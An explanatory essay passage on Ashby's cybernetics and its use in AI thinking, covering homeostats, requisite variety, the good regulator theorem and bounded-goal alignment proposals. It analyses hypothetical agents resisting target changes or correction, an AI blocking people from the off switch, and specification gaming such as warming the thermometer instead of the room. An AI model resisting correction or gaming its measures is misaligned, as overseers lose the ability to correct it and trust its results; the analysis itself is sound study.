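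Instead, Shalizi, Shalizi and Haslinger (2004), in *Quantifying Self-Organization with Optimal Predictors*, therefore measure how much information about the past an observer needs to predict the future as well as possible. For each point on the grid, they take its past, meaning the earlier events that could have affected it, and its future, meaning the later events it could affect. They put two pasts in the same group if they give the same probabilities for the future. The complexity C is the information needed to say which group a past belongs to. With eight equally common groups, C is three bits.

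C is zero for a grid of one unchanging colour, where there is only one future to predict. It is also zero for pure noise, where the past does not help predict the future. A system has organized itself if C rises and outside agents did not cause all of the rise.

They tried this on automata with four colours arranged in a cycle, on grids of 300 by 300 cells. A cell moves on to the next colour if at least T of its eight neighbours have that colour. Starting from noise, a threshold of T = 1 produces small uncoordinated oscillations, 2 produces rotating spirals, 3 produces colliding waves, and 4 produces solid blocks that never change. Before measuring, they expected the spirals to have the highest complexity and the waves the next highest, and could not rank the other two by eye. In all thirty runs at each threshold, C rose from near zero to a plateau, which was highest for the spirals, followed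 by the waves, the blocks and the oscillations. The results agreed well with their expectations, but they tested only one family of models and used their own intuitions as the standard.

Each automaton's rule stays the same throughout, so its organization in Ashby's sense never changes. Its organization in Shalizi's sense increases, and the two claims don't contradict each other. Measures of organization do disagree about the digit store, which goes from noise to a single constant value. Its redundancy rises from 0 to 1, but a measure that gives zero to both noise and uniformity would show no increase in organization.

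Ashby's worry about the outside agent comes up again in the second half of the definition. An isolated automaton has no outside agents, and random noise adds no structure. But if a system receives structured input, Shalizi and colleagues have no way to tell how much of the rise in C the input caused. They suggest treating this as a problem of cause and effect, or replacing the input with noise that has similar statistics and seeing what difference it makes. In *Self-Organization*, Shalizi calls the problem "exorcising demons" and admits he has only the vaguest notion of how to proceed. The cases he lists include the growth of embryos and learning (with or without a teacher), which Ashby had set out to explain.

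## How have Ashby's ideas been used in thinking about AI?

In November 1946, before Ashby built the homeostat, Alan Turing advised him not to build a special machine, because the ACE, the computer Turing was designing, could run the same experiments. *The Action of the Brain* (Greif, 2018) quotes the letter, in which Turing wrote that the ACE could "try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them". Ashby built the homeostat anyway. Archives Hub lists a later letter in which Ashby told Turing that he thought the ACE could imitate it. Both men were probably right, because nothing in Ashby's theory depends on the homeostat's magnets and water troughs.

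In December 1948 Ashby speculated that a perfected homeostat might play chess with more subtlety than its designer. That is possible in principle, because random settings can include some the designer never thought of. But the machine would still have to find them, and a blind search would involve the long waiting times Ashby later calculated. *The Thinking Machine* (Haug, 2016) recounts how magazines and radio shows at the time promoted the homeostat as an "artificial brain".

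Cybernetic research on self-organization declined in the 1960s. According to Keller (2009), in *Organisms, Machines, and Thunderstorms*, it ended with the triumph of the AI that Marvin Minsky promoted at MIT and the demise of Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, an early neural network project. Lists of conferences on self-organization show a gap of almost twenty years, from the mid-1960s to the early 1980s.

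### A homeostat on wheels

Battle built the light-seeking machine that Ashby had only imagined. The robot had two motors, each driven by one homeostat unit, and a processor calculated the homeostat's equations in place of magnets. Four photocells detected the direction and brightness of a single lamp. Battle treated the brightness and the two motor outputs as essential variables. The robot checked them every three seconds and chose new random connection strengths if any was out of bounds. It also chose new strengths after bumping into the lamp or straying too far from it. Battle counted a set of strengths as stable if it lasted a minute, or twenty checks.

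The robot found many stable sets. With one of them it drove backwards around the lamp about once every 6.7 seconds, and the brightness never fell below the minimum in the half minute that Battle plots. Many of the others made it spin on the spot, which also keeps the brightness steady.

This direct application of ultrastability shows that the principle can work in a moving machine. But Battle had made the search easy. Of the ten connection strengths, he had cut two and fixed four by hand, leaving the robot four to find. He had also processed the photocell readings so that the steering signals depended on the lamp's direction, not its distance. He does not report how many trials the robot needed, and success with four unknown strengths is weak evidence that the method would work with thousands.

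### Blind search and gradient descent

Neural networks also start from random settings, but training does not adjust them blindly. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes training as tuning a model's parameters to minimize a cost function, which measures how bad the model's outputs are. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates for every parameter which direction lowers the cost and how steeply, then moves all the parameters slightly in those directions.

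A made-up example shows how much this information helps. Suppose ten parameters can each take any value from 0 to 20, and each must come within half a unit of 3. A random draw succeeds for one parameter one time in twenty, so getting all ten right at once takes 20¹⁰ draws on average, or about ten trillion. Now let the error be the sum of (w − 3)² over all the parameters w. The slope for each parameter is 2(w − 3), and moving the parameter downhill by a quarter of its slope halves its distance from 3. Parameters that start at 11 are 8 units away, so four steps bring them within half a unit, whether there are ten parameters or a million.

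Ashby's separate parts would also work in this example, since a parameter with its own test needs only twenty draws on average. Gradient descent can handle more cases because it often works even when the best value of one parameter depends on the others. But it needs a graded measure of error, whereas the homeostat registered only whether a magnet had swung too far.

Ashby's 1947 argument applies to a neural network during training. If the weights count as variables, the learning rule stays fixed while the network's behaviour changes. But the same is true of any deterministic program that stores data, so the argument doesn't explain why training works.

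Both methods keep whatever worked under the conditions of the search, and it may fail under others. In the glass-fibre test, the homeostat's settings failed when Ashby removed the fibre. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes a related problem in AI. A trained model may come to pursue an objective of its own, which has to agree with the cost function only on the training data.

### Goals with an upper limit

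Roland Pihlakas's *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025) proposes giving AI systems several goals instead of one quantity to maximize. Each goal is to keep something from getting too high or too low, as an animal does with its temperature. Pihlakas draws on biology and control theory and does not mention Ashby, but his agent closely resembles an animal with several essential variables.

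A maximizer always has a reason to continue, whatever the cost to everything else, whereas an agent that wants about a hundred paperclips can stop. Pihlakas also objects to simply adding goals together, because eating twice as much does not make up for having nothing to drink. He suggests penalizing the square of each deviation, for example with

loss = w₁(x₁ − s₁)² + w₂(x₂ − s₂)² + …,

where x is the current level of each quantity, s its target and w its importance. Suppose food and water both have a target of 10 and a weight of 1. Levels of 20 and 0 add up to the same total as 10 and 10, but the first pair has a loss of 200 and the second a loss of zero.

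The homeostat stops searching once its variables stay within their limits, whereas a squared loss rewards every further improvement, however small. An agent minimizing this loss could go to great lengths to make sure it has exactly a hundred paperclips. Pihlakas sees the same danger in safety goals, where an agent might use the universe's resources to verify that it is safe unless the value of further checking diminishes.

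Pihlakas also claims that a homeostatic agent is easier to correct or switch off, for two reasons. The first is that such an agent assumes its targets may change. That would help, but it is a separate design feature that an agent with bounded goals can lack. The second is that an agent at rest has no strong incentive to prevent new goals. This is doubtful if the agent plans ahead. Suppose its target is a hundred paperclips, it has a hundred, and people want to change the target to zero. Under the present target, a future without paperclips has a loss of 10,000, while blocking the change keeps the loss at zero, so the agent has a reason to resist.

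The homeostat gives mixed evidence about whether a machine would resist correction. Moving its critical states changed its goal without resistance, but the homeostat could not foresee the change, so this tells us little about an agent that can. When Ashby reversed a connection by hand in the two-unit test, the machine found a setting that cancelled his change, because an ultrastable system responds to a correction that arrives through its surroundings as it would to any other disturbance.

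An agent can also keep the measured quantity in range while failing to do what its designer wanted. A heating system could keep a thermometer at 20 degrees by warming the thermometer while the room freezes. Battle's robot similarly met every condition he had set by spinning on the spot, which was not the behaviour that interested him. Designers can add more ranges to rule out such solutions, but only the ones they think of. Pihlakas lists badly combined measures among his open problems.

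### Can language models keep to a range?

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on tasks of this kind. Each model attempted each task ten times, for a hundred steps each time. The model saw the whole history of the run, with a separate reward for each goal.

In the simplest task, each model had to keep a number near a target despite a random change of −5 to +3 at each step. The model could add to the number or wait, but could not lower it. It earned one point for each unit it added. If the number was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost ten points for each unit of deviation. Both models mostly succeeded.

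When given two independent numbers to manage, both models tended to drive one of them far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini did well for about forty steps and then let the second number climb to 227 above the target. In another, it added larger and larger amounts, up to 325 in a single step, and finished 10,978 above. By then it was losing about 110,000 points a step to gain at most 325. A simple rule of adding to a number when it is below its target and otherwise waiting would have avoided this.

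In a third task, the models had to build up two totals evenly, dividing at most ten units between the totals at each step. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku soon put everything into the first total, which finished at 1,076 while the other finished at 154. The models did better when the instructions included a hint about balancing, but such failures still occurred.

The published runs illustrate failures, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no overall scores, so it is hard to tell how common the failures were. The models are also far weaker than those of late 2026. More importantly, Pihlakas and Kuriakose described bounded goals to models that other people had trained in other ways. The experiment shows that a clear description may not be enough, but it doesn't test whether training a model on a loss like the one above would make it safer, a remedy they suggest.

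### Requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby set out a limit on all controllers, the law of requisite variety. "Variety" means the number of distinct possibilities. A disturbance and the controller's response to it together determine the outcome. If different disturbances lead to different outcomes whenever the response is the same, a controller with R responses to D disturbances cannot reduce the number of outcomes below D/R.

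For example, let the disturbance be a number from 0 to 5, and let the controller subtract 0, 1 or 2 from it.

| Disturbance | Controller subtracts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |

Two outcomes remain, which is 6/3. No strategy could leave only one, because reaching the same outcome from all six disturbances takes six different responses.

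Some writers on AI safety infer from Ashby's law of requisite variety that humans cannot control AI systems more capable than themselves, though the law does not establish this on its own. They treat the AI's possible actions as the disturbances and argue that an AI with more options than its overseers will produce outcomes that the overseers cannot prevent.

Ashby's law of requisite variety assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes when the response to them is the same. Switching a machine off breaks that assumption, because the result is much the same whatever the machine was about to do. A capable AI might stop people from reaching the switch, but that claim about its abilities needs its own evidence.

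The law also concerns only the number of outcomes, not which ones are acceptable. If the overseers in the example would accept both 0 and 3, three responses are enough. They can also restrict what the AI can do, or extend their own responses by using other machines, which they would then have to trust too. Ashby explains in his book how hierarchies of regulators can amplify regulation.

The law is a more serious obstacle when each harmful action needs its own countermeasure, as different software flaws need different repairs. Even then, it gives only the minimum number of responses a controller needs. Battle cites it for the idea that a controller doesn't need to be more complex than its environment, but a controller with enough responses can still choose the wrong one.

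### Does every good controller contain a model?

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Many readers take it to mean that any successful controller, including an AI, must contain a model of its world.

*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* explains what Conant and Ashby proved. A system is in a random state S. The regulator observes S perfectly and chooses an action R, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. A regulator is good if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible and uses no unnecessary randomness.

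Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes chooses an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to B. Always choosing the outcome that is already more likely overall would make the distribution more uneven and lower the entropy, so the original regulator was not the best. For instance, suppose there are three equally likely states, and the regulator produces A in two of them and tosses a coin between A and B in the third. A then has a probability of 5/6, and the entropy is 0.65 bits. If the regulator always produces A in the third state too, the entropy is zero.

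The best regulator may still choose at random between actions that have the same outcome, but the second criterion excludes this. A good regulator's action is therefore a function of the system's state, which is all the theorem proves.

However, a function can be constant. If one action gives the same outcome in every state, a good regulator can take that action every time, and its behaviour then carries no information about the system. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a useful result, since a thermostat that reliably held a room at 350°F would achieve it. An ordinary thermostat falls outside the theorem because it measures the room's temperature, which is the outcome, and not the disturbances that affect it.

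*Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), a paper on learning, still introduces the theorem with the popular reading that effective controllers must internally model their environment. It then uses a newer theorem, because Conant and Ashby assume perfect knowledge of the system's state.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved that newer theorem in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. It covers agents that sense only part of their environment. They call an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states of agent and environment that the pair never leaves once inside. When the agent is in one of its states, an observer can then credit it with believing that the environment is in one of the states paired with that state in the set. They prove that these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives new input.

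A hypothetical thermostat switches a heater on at 20 degrees and off at 24. The room warms by one degree per step while the heater is on and cools by one degree per step while it is off. At the start of each step, the room is therefore between 20 and 23 degrees if the heater is on, and between 21 and 24 if it is off. An observer can treat those two ranges as the thermostat's beliefs, which are always true but very limited.

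Virgo and colleagues give an even simpler example, a doorstop, which has a single state and so a single belief that never changes. Every good regulator has a model in their sense, but the model may be trivial, and the observer chooses to attribute it to the regulator. They therefore reject Conant and Ashby's practical lesson that designing a regulator has to start with building a model.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reach a stronger conclusion from a stronger assumption. Their agents can pursue many different goals, including sequences of up to n subgoals, and succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. By offering such an agent a choice between two incompatible goals, one can learn which it is more likely to achieve. Enough of these choices reveal the probability p that a given action leads from one state to another,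 with an error of at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If p is ½ and the agent succeeds only half as often as the best one, the error is at most 0.32 for sequences of 11 subgoals and 0.1 for sequences of 101. An agent that can handle long tasks must therefore have accurate information about its world, even if it often fails. But if an agent has to choose well only for the next step, its choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

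Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The researchers suggest that people could use the recovered models to check the plans of capable agents, but caution that the agents may not use the recovered information to plan. The proof covers only environments that the agent observes fully. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent observes only partly.

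Both theorems came more than seventy years after the homeostat, and neither depends on it. Virgo and colleagues replace Conant and Ashby's notion of a model, while Richens and colleagues deny that the 1970 theorem gives meaningful evidence of a model. The result of Richens and colleagues does not apply to the homeostat, because the homeostat cannot take on new multi-step goals. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the meaning of "world model" remains ambiguous, and that even a rule for choosing actions can be viewed as implicitly containing a model.

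The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, a theory that organisms persist by keeping their sensory inputs unsurprising, also has links to Ashby. Virgo and colleagues see the influence of the 1970 theorem in some papers on the principle. Their work began partly as an attempt to remove the approximations in Friston's 2019 version, though they do not know whether their work and his are precisely related. Friston has also cited Ashby's 1947 paper as an early work on self-organization. The paper is a fair historical reference, but it does not support the principle, because its argument about apparent reorganization doesn't imply that organisms keep themselves in order or predict what they will sense. The essential variables in Ashby's 1952 book are a closer precedent.
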